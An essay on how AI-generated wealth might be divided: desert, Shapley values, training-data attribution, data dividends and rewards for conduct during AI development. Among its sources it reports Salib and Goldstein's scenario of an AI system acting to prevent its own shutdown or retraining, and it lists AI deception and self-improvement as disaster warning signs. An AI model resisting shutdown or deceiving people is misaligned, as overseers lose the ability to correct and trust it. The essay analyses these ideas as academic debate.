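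Behrle concludes that the right ratio must be less than ten to one. As a rough illustration, suppose half of each person's marginal product goes to the builders, who share it equally. The most productive person then gets 554.5 bushels and each of the others 104.5, a ratio of a little over five to one.

Behrle argues that a modern economy resembles this house. A bank analyst's spreadsheets are worth a lot only because other people generate electricity, drive lorries and run the companies the analyst studies. If all the power workers stopped, the analyst's work would be worth nothing, but if one of them stopped, hardly anyone would notice. So the difference the power workers make together is much larger than the sum of the differences they make individually.

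Mulligan suggests dividing the joint surplus in proportion to whatever individual differences can be found. Behrle replies with a slightly different example, in which ninety-nine builders each account for 0.001 per cent of the house's effect and the last accounts for 0.1 per cent. All one hundred together account for less than 0.2 per cent, yet the proportional rule would give half of everything to the last builder. It seems absurd for such small contributions to determine how everything is divided.

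This is a strong argument against people who claim their whole marginal product, but it is less clear how much they should give up. Crediting half to the group is only one possibility, and someone might argue that the house helped everybody equally, so the ratio should stay at ten to one. The argument also loses much of its force under full automation. If machines generate the electricity and drive the lorries, a strike by all the power workers and drivers would change nothing. Ordinary workers could no longer say that the rich depend on them, at a time when they had lost their wages and most needed a reason to claim a share.

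### Inherited knowledge

They could still point to the past. In a 2000 essay for *Boston Review*, Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI research, compared rich and poor countries. He concluded that "social capital", mainly shared knowledge and institutions, must produce at least about 90 per cent of income in a country like the United States. Suppose a bus driver earns $40,000 a year in a rich country, and an equally skilled driver earns $4,000 in a poor one. The difference, 90 per cent of the higher income, seems to come from the society and not from the driver. Simon thought this could morally justify a flat income tax of 90 per cent, though he suggested 70.

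Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly developed the idea in *Unjust Deserts* (2008), drawing on research into the causes of growth. In the best-known of these studies, from 1957, Solow found that output per hour of work in the United States doubled between 1909 and 1949, and attributed about seven eighths of the increase to technical change and the rest to more capital per worker. Alperovitz and Daly argued that most of today's wealth is therefore a gift from the past, and that society has a better claim to it than the people who now collect it.

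Neither figure measures what society deserves. Simon's 90 per cent is the share of the driver's income that would disappear without the driver's society, but all of the income would disappear without the driver. The two contributions add up to 190 per cent, which is the problem Sen raised against the other side. Solow's figure concerns growth rather than total output, and he calculated technical change as whatever was left after accounting for capital and labour. That remainder includes better management, better schooling and inventions by people who were alive at the time and earned money from them. The figures do show that nobody could produce much without what earlier people discovered, but that was already plausible, and it does not establish who should get the money.

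Mankiw accepts that the rich benefit from roads, courts and schools, but thinks the government should charge for these at their marginal value, as for any other input. He notes that the richest 1 per cent of Americans already pay about a third of their income in tax, and asks why that is not enough. His reply works better for roads than for knowledge, because roads wear out with use and knowledge such as calculus does not. If everyone can use an idea freely, competition should pass most of its benefits on to customers. An AI company keeps a large profit only if it also controls something scarce, such as chips, secret methods or a patent, and the argument from inherited knowledge is strongest against that profit.

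If living producers do not deserve the part of output that comes from inherited knowledge, it does not follow that society does. The people who discovered calculus and electricity are dead, and Behrle holds that the dead have no claim to current output, so their contributions do not reduce what the living deserve. But the dead's inability to claim a share does not make living producers deserve it. If someone finds the wallet of a stranger who died without heirs, the finder does not deserve the money, and neither do the other people in the street. A government that paid for particular research can claim to have contributed to its results, but most members of the public contributed no more to calculus than the owner of an AI company did.

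The most defensible conclusion is that nobody deserves the inherited part. It is then like the manna on Ackerman's planet, which egalitarians would divide equally. Suppose, following Simon, that the inherited part is 900 of the 1,000 units and that the owner and the writer deserve equal parts of the remaining 100. The owner and the writer would get 275 units each, and the clerk and the heir 225 each. Equality, rather than desert, justifies most of this nearly equal division.

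### Owners, builders and people without work

If AI did all the work, owners would contribute capital but no labour. Clark would have credited them with whatever their capital produced. But a machine's product is not obviously its owner's product, and Sen objected that the argument moves from "being more productive" to "owning more productive resources" without justification. Bauer replied that resources produce nothing until someone puts them to use. An owner who chooses promising projects does contribute something, but one who leaves every choice to an AI adviser contributes only permission to use the capital.

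Owners can also appeal to sacrifice and risk. Someone who went without a car to fund an early AI laboratory gave up something real and could have lost it all. This supports a reward, but hardly an unlimited one. At the 20 per cent return used earlier, 1,000 units become 237,000 in thirty years, although the owner gave up the car only once. Leaving a billion invested is not much of a sacrifice for someone who has nothing they want to buy with it. The case is weaker still for heirs. In the 3:16 AM interview *Meritocracy Rules*, Mulligan says that inherited wealth and the interest on it are undeserved because they reflect the merits of one's ancestors. He would restrict inheritance severely or even ban it. If machines did all the work and fortunes passed from parents to children, a consistent meritocrat would eventually have to oppose most private wealth.

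The people who built the AI have a better claim, since desert usually depends on what people have done and doesn't end when they stop working. The size of their claim depends on what would have happened without them, as in Nozick's argument that patents should expire. If a researcher makes a discovery that produces 1,000 units a year, and somebody else would have made it a year later, the researcher has contributed 1,000 units in total, the value of having it a year early. Writers whose texts were used to train the system also helped build it, and they may have a claim even if nobody employed them. Whether builders deserve reward for their conduct, for instance if they took reckless risks, is a separate question.

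A strict contribution rule gives nothing to people whose work no longer has any value. The clerk may be as skilled and willing as ever, but under this rule deserves no pay because a machine does the job for less. Mankiw's theory would still permit a transfer if richer people cared enough about the clerk to want one. But if they stopped caring, the clerk would have no grounds for complaint, which is hard to accept. Nobody thinks that small children or severely disabled people deserve to go hungry because they produce nothing. We feed them because they need food.

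A defender of desert can say that contribution is a fair test only while people can contribute, and that other principles apply when they cannot. The clerk could also appeal to decades of past work, much as a pensioner does. Comparative desert might even support equality. If no living person contributes anything, they are all equally deserving, and giving one more than another would need some other justification. But this would apply only after the claims of savers and builders had run out, which could take a generation or more.

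### Whether AI systems could deserve a share

If contribution were enough for desert, AI systems would have the largest claims in an automated economy. Clark had already ruled this out, writing that "only a sentient being has claims". Sunlight and tractors contribute to a harvest, but nobody thinks they deserve part of it. To deserve a share, an AI system would need to be able to benefit from a reward, and perhaps also to be responsible for what it does. No one knows whether any system meets the first condition. If one did, it would be hard to say why its work should count for less than a person's, especially for people who justify their own fortunes by what they contributed.

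The best-known case for AI property rights does not depend on whether AI systems deserve what they produce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein define AGI by what it can do, without assuming that it is conscious. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which a company wants to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system wants to prevent this. Each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace. They argue that contracts could change these incentives. If people could trade computing power for a cancer cure, and both sides expected many more such bargains, each would lose more than it gained by destroying the other. The system must be able to keep what it earns, or the contracts would be worthless to it. Companies already have such rights, although nobody supposes they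 are conscious.

Under this argument, a dangerous system that had never done anything useful could have property rights, while a harmless one that had worked hard for years might not. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* adds an economic argument, comparing AI systems without rights to serfs. It cites a finding that the abolition of serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent, and argues that AI systems which keep part of what they produce will also work harder and invent more. The comparison holds only if the systems have goals to spend the money on, since a system without any would not withhold effort. The article argues that faster growth would eventually leave people better off even if AI systems came to consume half of all resources. It also suggests taxing rich AI systems to limit inequality. Someone who believed that the systems deserved their earnings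 might object to such a tax, but the arguments from safety and growth allow it as long as enough incentive remains.

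## Measuring who contributed what

Dividing AI wealth by contribution requires a list of contributors, a measure of what they produced and a way to split it. Whether contribution creates desert is a separate question. The four-person example assumes that the owner and the writer are the only contributors and that they made 1,000 units. The split is harder, because their marginal products add up to 1,800 units, which is more than they made.

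### When marginal products add up

Marginal products add up to total output if production has constant returns to scale, meaning that multiplying every input by some number multiplies output by the same number. A baker who opens a second bakery with the same ovens and the same number of staff bakes twice as much bread. If F(K, L) is the output from K units of capital and L units of labour, then F(λK, λL) = λF(K, L) for any positive number λ. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives a case of Euler's theorem:

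K × (marginal product of capital) + L × (marginal product of labour) = F(K, L).

Paying every unit its marginal product then uses up all the output. Suppose output is √(KL), with 100 units each of capital (K) and labour (L). Output is 100 and each unit has a marginal product of 0.5, so capital and labour receive 50 each.

The theorem only covers small units. If all the workers in this example left together, or all the capital disappeared, output would fall from 100 to zero, so each side could claim the full 100. One engineer among thousands is a small unit, but the only owner of an AI system is not, and that is enough to explain why the claims in the four-person example are too large.

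AI may also break the condition of constant returns. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains why ideas can break it. Ideas are nonrival: any number of people can use one at the same time. A company that builds a second computer factory needs new machines and workers but can reuse the old design. Doubling the machines and workers therefore doubles output, and improving the design as well more than doubles it. If machines and workers earn their marginal products, their earnings use up the entire output and leave nothing for whoever had the idea. Equitable Growth's *What Assumptions Matter for Growth Theory?* quotes the economist Dietz Vollrath, who says that only two of these three statements can be true: rival inputs, such as machines and workers, have constant returns; rival inputs earn their marginal products; and ideas earn something.

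Training texts and trained models are nonrival too, since one novel can help to train any number of models and a company can run any number of copies of each model. To estimate how much this matters, the research group Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × T^c, where T is the computing power used to train a model, I is the computing power used to run it, and c measures how well extra training can replace extra running. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both T and I quadruples output, and paying every unit of T and I its marginal product would take 1 + c times total output, or twice what there is.

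There is some evidence that returns to training are falling. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) describes research in which the best models gain less and less from additional computing power, so models with small budgets eventually catch up. But the problem remains as long as c is above zero. If c is 0.2, marginal products still add up to 120 per cent of output. Epoch AI expects more training to stop helping at some point. The whole output would then go to the computing power that runs the models, leaving nothing for the people who trained them or wrote the texts.

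### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide a joint product so that the shares always sum to the total. If contributors join a project one at a time and each receives whatever their arrival adds to output, latecomers may do better or worse than early arrivals. The Shapley value therefore averages what each person adds over every possible order of joining.

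| Who joins first | Owner adds | Writer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 200 | 800 |
| Writer | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average | 600 | 400 |

The owner gets 600 and the writer 400. The clerk and the heir add nothing at any point in any order, so they get nothing, and including them does not change the other shares. (The asset stolen from the heir's grandparent did help to fund the business, but the heir's claim to it comes from the robbery and not from any contribution the heir made.)

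In general, let n be the number of contributors and v(S) the output that a group S could produce without the others. Person i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out person i, and |S| is the number of people in it. The second bracket is what person i adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before person i.

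Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all of these axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to total output.
- **Symmetry:** two people who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Null player:** someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if people work on two projects, each person's share of the combined output is the sum of their shares of the two outputs.

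Most people would accept the first three axioms. Additivity is more of a technical convenience, but the proof depends on it. With two contributors, the Shapley value gives each what they could have made alone and splits the rest equally, so the owner gets 200 plus half of the remaining 800. One could instead split the rest in proportion to what each could have made alone. The writer's texts produce nothing without an AI, so the owner would take all 1,000 units. This proportional rule satisfies the first three axioms in the example and fails only additivity. It would be odd to tell the writer that they are owed 400 units because of a condition about combining projects. An equal split of the gains from cooperation may well be fair, but the proof does not show that it is.

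Applying the formula to a real company also requires estimating what the company would have earned without each possible combination of contributors, because nobody can observe those earnings.

### Writers who can be replaced

The writer receives 400 units only if nobody else has equally useful texts. Suppose m writers have such texts, and the owner needs only one writer's texts to reach 1,000. The owner then gets less than 1,000 only when arriving before every writer, which happens in 1/(m + 1) of the orders. The writers together receive 800/(m + 1).

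| Writers with equally useful texts | Each writer | All the writers | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 2 | 133.3 | 266.7 | 733.3 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 80 | 920 |
| 99 | 0.08 | 8 | 992 |

With two or more writers, each one's marginal product is zero, because the owner could manage without any one of them. The Shapley value gives each writer a little more, but still almost nothing when there are many writers. Free substitutes also reduce a writer's share. If the owner could have made 800 using only old books that are out of copyright, a single writer would receive 100.

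Now suppose the 99 writers form a union that licenses all of their texts or none. They count as one contributor and receive 400 units, about 4 each, which is fifty times what they would get separately, though their texts are no better than before. Shapley's axioms do not determine whether to count the writers as one contributor or as 99, yet nearly all of their pay depends on that choice. The Berggruen Institute, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Data Dividends*, favours treating them as a group because the value of data comes mainly from combining what many people supply. The owner could object that the union gets its larger share by threatening to withhold every text at once, so the share reflects bargaining power rather than contribution.

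### Valuing data in real models

In 2019 the computer scientists Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied Shapley's formula to training data in a method called Data Shapley. Each training example counts as a contributor, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. A hundred examples can form about 10³⁰ different groups, so nobody could train a model on each. As *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains, the method instead puts the examples in random orders, adds them one by one and records how much each improves the model. It stops each order early if further examples make hardly any difference. It still has to retrain the model many times, so researchers could only use it on very small models.

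Counting fewer contributors makes the problem easier. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) treats each copyright owner as one contributor, however many works they own. It measures v(S) by how likely a model trained on the works in S would be to produce the same picture or text as the real model. One test had four contributors, Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and so required only 16 combinations. The largest share of the credit for a picture went to the painter whose style it resembled. When a picture had nothing to do with any of them, the shares were nearly equal, so each painter would still collect about a quarter of the fee, which seems unfair. The method also doesn't determine how much of the revenue the AI company keeps, so it could divide the writers' 400 units among them but could not show that 400 is the right total.

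Another approach is to measure contributions while the model learns, so that it has to be trained only once. Training consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the model to predict a batch of texts slightly better. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) estimate how much each text in the batch helped the model predict a chosen test text. In the simplest version, they compare the direction in which the training text pushes the model with the direction that would improve its predictions of the test text. The closer the two directions are, the more credit the training text gets, and its score is its total credit across all steps.

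They tried this on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which took about four days to train on a single chip. The simplest version of the method added almost no time. A more exact version, in which similar texts share the credit, roughly doubled the training time. About 16 per cent of the texts had negative scores, meaning the model would have learned faster without them, so under a strict contribution rule their writers would presumably owe money.

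The experiment also supports the case of writers whose work an AI system uses without copying it. When the test text was a new story on a similar topic, the original training text ranked about 142nd out of some 320,000 by contribution, while a search for matching words ranked it around 20,900th.

Newer tools can handle much larger models, but researchers have not tested their accuracy at the same scale. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four high-end chips to run their software on models with up to 110 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but they checked its accuracy only on models with up to 7 billion. To check it, they retrained the model without each of 50 short training texts in turn and compared the results with the software's estimates. On the smallest model, the best method's ranking of the texts had a correlation of 0.845 with the true ranking,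 where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the training set in this test had only about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while large models learn from trillions. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes methods that establish cause and effect as prohibitively expensive for large models.

Removing one text at a time also measures each text's marginal product, not its Shapley value, so software that passed this test perfectly would give almost no credit to a text with many near-copies.

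Paying contributors requires more than ranking them correctly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, trained a music generator on the work of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They compared the true effects of leaving out each artist with estimates from two popular methods. The methods were about equally good at ranking the artists, but their scores differed roughly a thousandfold in scale. A platform could correct a uniform difference in scale by dividing every score by the total, but no rescaling could reconcile the scores of several artists, which were positive under one method and negative under the other.

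Zhang and colleagues also work out when a musician should receive royalties rather than a fixed fee. Let I measure how well the estimates track true contributions, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect, and let α be the musician's dislike of risk. If the aim is to match pay to contribution without making income too unpredictable, the best royalty rate is I/α, with the rest paid as a fixed fee. For the median artist in the experiment, with α = 2, the rate is about 2.4 per cent. At most one of the 22 artists had estimates precise enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee, and none did in another test with 100 artists. A platform interested only in profit would pay no royalties however good the estimates were, because it would have to compensate musicians for the risk.

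Paying by measured contribution would also give companies a reason to change the measurements. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a small language model on twenty books and imagined that fifteen of the authors were entitled to payment. They then trained it further on those fifteen authors' books and made it partly forget the five free ones. Although the model now depended more on the fifteen authors' work, their share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26 under one widely used method and to 60 under another. Such methods tend to give more credit to texts that the model has learned badly, so the free books appeared to matter more.

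The company would not have to falsify anything or even know which method the auditor used. However, the model's accuracy in predicting new passages by the fifteen authors fell from 68 to 48 per cent, although its writing resembled theirs more closely than before. A milder version, without the forgetting, reduced the authors' share only to 65 cents and lowered accuracy less. Nobody has shown that the trick works on a large commercial model, but any company that pays by such a method would have a motive to look for a version that does.

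### What a data dividend would come to

A data dividend is a payment to the people whose data AI companies use. One way to estimate a fair amount is to calculate the cost of producing the data again. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates this cost for 64 language models. It assumes that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. Even with these low assumptions, writing the texts would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, and over $10 billion for many recent models.

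Divided among everyone alive, $10 billion is a one-time payment of about $1.25 each. If only Americans received it, they would get about $29 each. Kandpal and Raffel chose their assumptions to produce a low figure. Their method puts the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million. If all training text cost that much per word, the $10 billion would become about $3.7 trillion, or roughly $470 for each person alive. These figures measure labour, though, not contribution, since a page of spam takes as long to type as a page of physics but may make the model worse.

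A share of AI income would be closer to a contribution rule. Suppose that AI companies made $100 billion in profit a year and that suppliers of data received 40 per cent of it, the same share as the writer in the example. Everyone alive would get about $5 a year. If AI instead added as much as the world now produces, roughly $120 trillion a year, and suppliers of data received a tenth of that, the dividend would be about $1,500. But AI systems might by then learn mostly from their own experience, which would reduce the share that people could claim for their data.

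The Web3 Foundation has a much larger estimate. It values an American's personal data between the ages of 13 and 73 at $610,000 to $1.08 million, according to Oliveira in *Tech companies could earn up to $1 million per US resident*. That is at least $10,000 a year per person, or about $2.5 trillion a year for everyone in that age group, roughly ten times what advertisers spent online in the United States in 2024. The estimate is a poor guide to an AI dividend because it covers every commercial use of personal data and comes from an organisation that campaigns for people to control their data.

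The method of payment matters as well as the total. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated several payment designs and found that seemingly harmless choices can send most of the money to a few people or create gaps between demographic groups. Given how unreliable individual scores are, a flat payment may be more accurate as well as simpler. A fee on whatever AI systems generate could fund it. *The AI Dividend* proposes such a fee, with exemptions for small organisations and for systems that use only private data with explicit permission. Vincent has since suggested a tax based on the presumption that more capable systems draw more heavily on shared data. A company could avoid the tax by showing which data its system's abilities came from. This would at least give companies a reason to improve the measurements, though Keating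 and colleagues' results suggest that someone else should check them.

### Contributors missing from the list

These methods score texts, pictures and songs, but many other people help to produce AI, and including them changes everyone's share. Suppose that the owner in the example is two parties, an AI laboratory and a chip maker, and that neither can produce anything without the other. The Shapley value gives each of them 366.7 units, and the writer's share falls from 400 to 266.7 even though the texts are as useful as before. If a government research programme is equally indispensable, the laboratory, the chip maker and the government get 266.7 each and the writer gets 200.

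Chip makers have little need for a new rule to pay them, because AI companies already spend heavily on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If the windfall is what remains after such costs, giving chip makers a share would pay them twice.

Data labellers, who grade a model's answers or write examples for it to imitate, are also paid, but Kandpal and Raffel cite rates as low as $1 an hour (and as high as $50). The methods above could score the labellers' work, since it becomes training data, but the company usually owns that data. Keating and colleagues count data a company already owns as free, so in a scheme like theirs the labellers' contribution would reduce what the company owes to authors and earn the labellers nothing.

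Users contribute conversations and ratings, and they benefit from using AI in return. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates consumer surplus, the benefit people receive beyond what they pay, at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. An AI company could argue that this is a kind of data dividend. But people receive it for using AI, not for helping to build it, so an author whose books trained a chatbot gets none of it if they never use one.

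Public money paid for much of the early research. The American government's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion on AI and related computing between 1983 and 1993. In 2023 the National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for making chips in the United States. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* also had some support from the foundation. Apart from the chip subsidies, these sums look small beside Anthropic's spending in a single quarter. But the cost of research doesn't measure its contribution, which depends on how much longer companies would have taken to make the same discoveries themselves.

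It is also unclear who should collect the public's share. Paying it to the taxpayers who funded the research would send most of it to a few rich countries, although people all over the world wrote the texts. Within one country, paying taxpayers would spread the wealth more widely than a contribution rule otherwise does. If the government in the example divided its 266.7 units equally among the owner, the writer, the clerk and the heir, the clerk and the heir would receive 66.7 each.

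## Rewarding conduct during AI's development

Dividing wealth by contribution to output gives nothing to an engineer who delays a profitable AI system for a year to fix a dangerous fault. The delay may even count against the engineer, since output would have been higher without it. Yet if the fault could have killed everyone, few people did more for those who survived. Some writers on AI safety therefore suggest waiting until AI has arrived safely, working out who helped, and giving those people larger shares.

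The rule bases desert on how someone's conduct affected the chance of a good outcome. It is also meant to give people who expect it a reason to behave well now.

### Four rules and the behaviour they encourage

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, compares four ways to divide resources once superintelligent AI exists and serves human interests. His short answer is that people should ask the AI what to do. But he thinks the question deserves attention earlier, because a rule can influence people before AI arrives only if they expect the rule to be applied.

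| Who gets the resources | What people have reason to do now | Hubinger's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls resources, including AI systems, today | Gain control of AI, even at the expense of making it safe | The owners may use the resources badly |
| Everyone now alive, in equal parts | Spread their ideals and create more people who share them | Living people would become oligarchs over everyone born later |
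| Whoever or whatever creates the most value with them, regardless of the past | Nothing in particular | Living people may refuse to agree |
| People in proportion to the social value they created | Do good | Past benefactors may not go on doing good |

Some people already expect their wealth to carry over into a world transformed by AI. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor, said he was saving to buy galaxies. The AI Futures Project worries that if people expected bargaining power to determine how the future is divided, they would compete for it while AI was improving fastest, when they most needed to cooperate.

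Hubinger comes closest to endorsing the rule that ignores the past and puts resources where they create the most value. One version of this rule would have AI act on what people would want after much longer reflection. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* discuss the objection that someone who had reflected for a thousand years might want things their present self finds alien.

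Hubinger thinks this rule creates no bad incentives, but one of his critics disagrees. The most valuable use of the world's matter might leave no room for living people. Selfish people who expected an AI to replace them with happier beings would try to stop it, or would just enjoy the time they had left. The rule is harmless only if people expect to benefit from it. A compromise might win them over. A forum user called UmamiCuboid asks how much of the universe living people would have to be promised before they accepted a handover to a well-aligned AI, and would be surprised if the answer were all of it.

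Of the four rules, Hubinger prefers some mixture of creating the most value and rewarding past good conduct, though he expects a superintelligent AI to find something better. Rewarding good conduct gives people an incentive that creating the most value does not. Limiting the reward keeps the heroes of the 2020s from running everything afterwards. He would consider it a failure if control of resources, equality or past merit alone determined the division.

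### Replies in favour of equal shares

One reply to Hubinger defends equal division among people alive now and accepts that it favours them. It argues that they have no reason to give up what they want for the sake of people who do not yet exist. A utilitarian who wants resources to produce as much happiness as possible can spend their own share on that, but should not make everyone else fund it. The reply also gives little weight to the incentive to create more people, because AI may arrive too soon for it to matter.

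Someone else answered that people who did not know whether they would be born early or late would never give everything to the early ones. The defender of equal shares saw no reason to imagine such ignorance, because later people might be modified or otherwise differ so much from people alive now that the two groups would not be interchangeable. The defender added that nobody has to commit to sharing with later generations beforehand, because if there is a sound argument for it, a superintelligent adviser will explain it to the owners. This assumes that the owners will listen. Equal shares at least spread the risk that they won't, because no single selfish person would hold very much.

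### The gambler who succeeds

Rewarding actual results can encourage people to risk a catastrophe. In an example from the replies to Hubinger, someone can act alone, with a 10 per cent chance of saving the world and a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies, or leave the job to somebody else, who has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding.

Suppose that the owner from the four-person example faces this choice, and that success creates the usual 1,000 units. Whoever succeeds receives 400 units, and the owner receives 50 if someone else does. Acting alone is worth 0.10 × 400 = 40 units to the owner on average, and holding back is worth 0.15 × 50 = 7.5. The owner also wants to live. If the owner values survival at s units, acting alone is better for the owner when

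0.10 × (400 + s) > 0.15 × (50 + s),

which is true whenever s is below 650. An owner who cares enough about power will therefore gamble, although this makes everyone, including the owner, more likely to die.

Threatening to punish failure does not help, because nobody would survive it. An assessor will therefore only meet gamblers who succeeded. The assessor may then credit the owner with all 1,000 units, or with 850 after allowing for the 15 per cent chance that the other person would have succeeded. But the owner's decision lowered the chance of success from 15 to 10 per cent, so its expected value was (0.10 − 0.15) × 1,000 = −50 units. A rule that rewards good conduct has to be based on this expected value.

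The expected figure depends on whose probabilities the assessor uses. If the assessor uses the owner's sincere beliefs, overconfidence raises the score. An owner who believed success was 95 per cent likely would score +800 for a decision that deserves −50.

Physical probabilities, meaning how often the same action would have worked if history were rerun many times, do not solve the problem either. One proposal starts everyone with equal influence and reduces it in proportion to the harm they do. Someone whose actions destroyed two thirds of possible futures would keep a third of their influence. But an untested AI design probably either works nearly every time or fails nearly every time, and the 10 per cent reflects the builders' ignorance about which. If the design turns out to work, the assessor will find that it would have worked in, say, 99 per cent of possible futures, and the gambler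 will keep 99 per cent of their influence. The assessor instead needs to know what a careful person would have concluded from the evidence available at the time.

A ceiling on rewards makes gambling less attractive. If the owner could receive at most 100 units for saving the world, acting alone would be in the owner's interest only if they valued survival at less than 50. If bystanders received as much as the rescuer, it would never be in the owner's interest. But a low ceiling also gives people less reason to make large sacrifices.

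If rewards can't fall below zero, people with no other claim have nothing to lose by trying something enormous and hoping that the assessor approves. Some of Hubinger's readers considered severe punishment for survivors who had been reckless, while others objected that nobody should ever try to make another person's life as bad as possible. Giving everyone an ordinary share and taking part of it away from the reckless would penalize them without cruelty.

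Penalties could also begin before the catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that AI developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that resemble the start of a disaster. The amount would be

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims, N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to it, and M and F are numbers that the law would set (with F greater than 1). The signs include an AI that improves itself, deceives people on purpose or steals property. If M is 10, H is 5 and F is 2, an accident with no warning signs costs the developer 15, and one with three costs 120. A developer might have to buy insurance, which would make reckless projects expensive in advance. But this works only if dangerous systems cause small accidents before large ones. Someone whose first failure kills everyone never pays.

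### The tenth reserved for altruists

The space plan in *AI 2040* contains a modest version of this reward. It sets aside 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

The size of the prize would depend on how many people qualified. With 20 billion galaxies, 8 billion people and 10 per cent of the galaxies reserved for altruists, an equal division of the rest would give each person 2.25 galaxies. Each altruist would get another 2,000 if a million people qualified, but only 2.5 more if a tenth of humanity did.

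A critic of the scenario doubts that such a prize would change much, because people who fear a permanent underclass will try to accumulate wealth rather than rely on winning a reward for goodness. Estimated galaxy prices partly support this objection. If buyers spent 1 per cent of the world's assets on all the galaxies combined, each galaxy would cost about $250, and a prize of 2,000 would be worth $500,000, which some AI engineers can earn in a year. If all the galaxies together cost as much as everything people now own, the prize would be worth $50 million and might compete with a career in finance.

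The critic also expects people to game the test, as Goodhart's law predicts: a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Someone who wanted 2,000 galaxies would give money where the gift was sure to be recorded, and would join whichever cause the judges were likely to admire. A nurse who looked after a neighbour for ten years might never think of applying.

How much gaming matters depends on the purpose of the reserve. If the aim is to encourage good behaviour, a selfish person who funds useful safety research to win a prize has done what the prize was meant to encourage, and the only problem is conduct that looks helpful but isn't. If the aim is to give altruists what they deserve, the selfish donor should get nothing, because the donation was an investment. The prize must be announced in advance to work as an incentive, but announcing it makes real altruists harder to identify.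 A surprise prize would avoid this problem but wouldn't change anyone's behaviour.

### Whether founders and early investors deserve less

Rewarding good conduct with a larger share presumably means giving a smaller share to people who acted recklessly. One critic of Bostrom's proposal for open investment in AI had declined to invest in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round because they did not want to suggest that starting another AI company was good for safety. That round valued Anthropic at $1 billion, and by the time the critic wrote about Bostrom's proposal, the company was planning a round at $170 billion. In the critic's view, founders and early investors made a catastrophe more likely, so their contribution to civilisation was negative. Letting them own an unusually large part of the future would therefore be unfair and would teach others to do the same.

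The AI Futures Project thinks that AI companies are on course for a disaster and guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger. It suggests that they may be going ahead because they see themselves as a lesser evil than their rivals. If that is their reason, they may be wrong without being selfish, and whoever writes a rule that rewards conduct has to decide whether a sincere mistake should count against someone as much as greed.

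A defender of open investment replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people gained by investing time or money under the existing rules. The defender noted that income elsewhere in the economy has little to do with whether someone raised or lowered the risk of human extinction. Most people also still approved of developing better AI. Disapproval could therefore affect how much praise the founders receive without affecting their property. Governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate on income above $1 trillion. Under that rule, someone who made $3 trillion would pay an extra $200 billion.

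The presumption is reasonable for property people already hold. Few would want a government to decide in 2040 that a lawful investment made in 2021 had been a crime. But the presumption doesn't entitle founders to an extra reward from a reserve for good conduct, since nobody promised them one. It also doesn't protect risks people take after a government has announced a new rule, so the earlier the government announces the rule, the weaker the argument from existing rules becomes.

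### What an assessor would need to know

An assessor would have to know what each person did, what they could have known, and what would have happened otherwise. The last can be hard to establish, as the dispute about investing in Anthropic shows. One participant argued that a single person's money made no difference, because the company would have found it elsewhere. Another answered that early investors are harder to replace than later ones, and that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because people worried about safety seemed to endorse it. An investor would also find it harder to criticise the company later. If the second participant is right, the investment helped to create a leading AI company, and the assessor would still have to decide whether the world was safer with Anthropic in it.

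People who share the same fears disagree about this. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argues with Scott Alexander about what employees should do if they believe their AI company is reckless. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", means resigning and warning governments and the press. Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep open a plan in which the more responsible companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Vitalik replies that this is effectively the same plan that people who openly want to dominate have, since both groups assume that the good side should accelerate.

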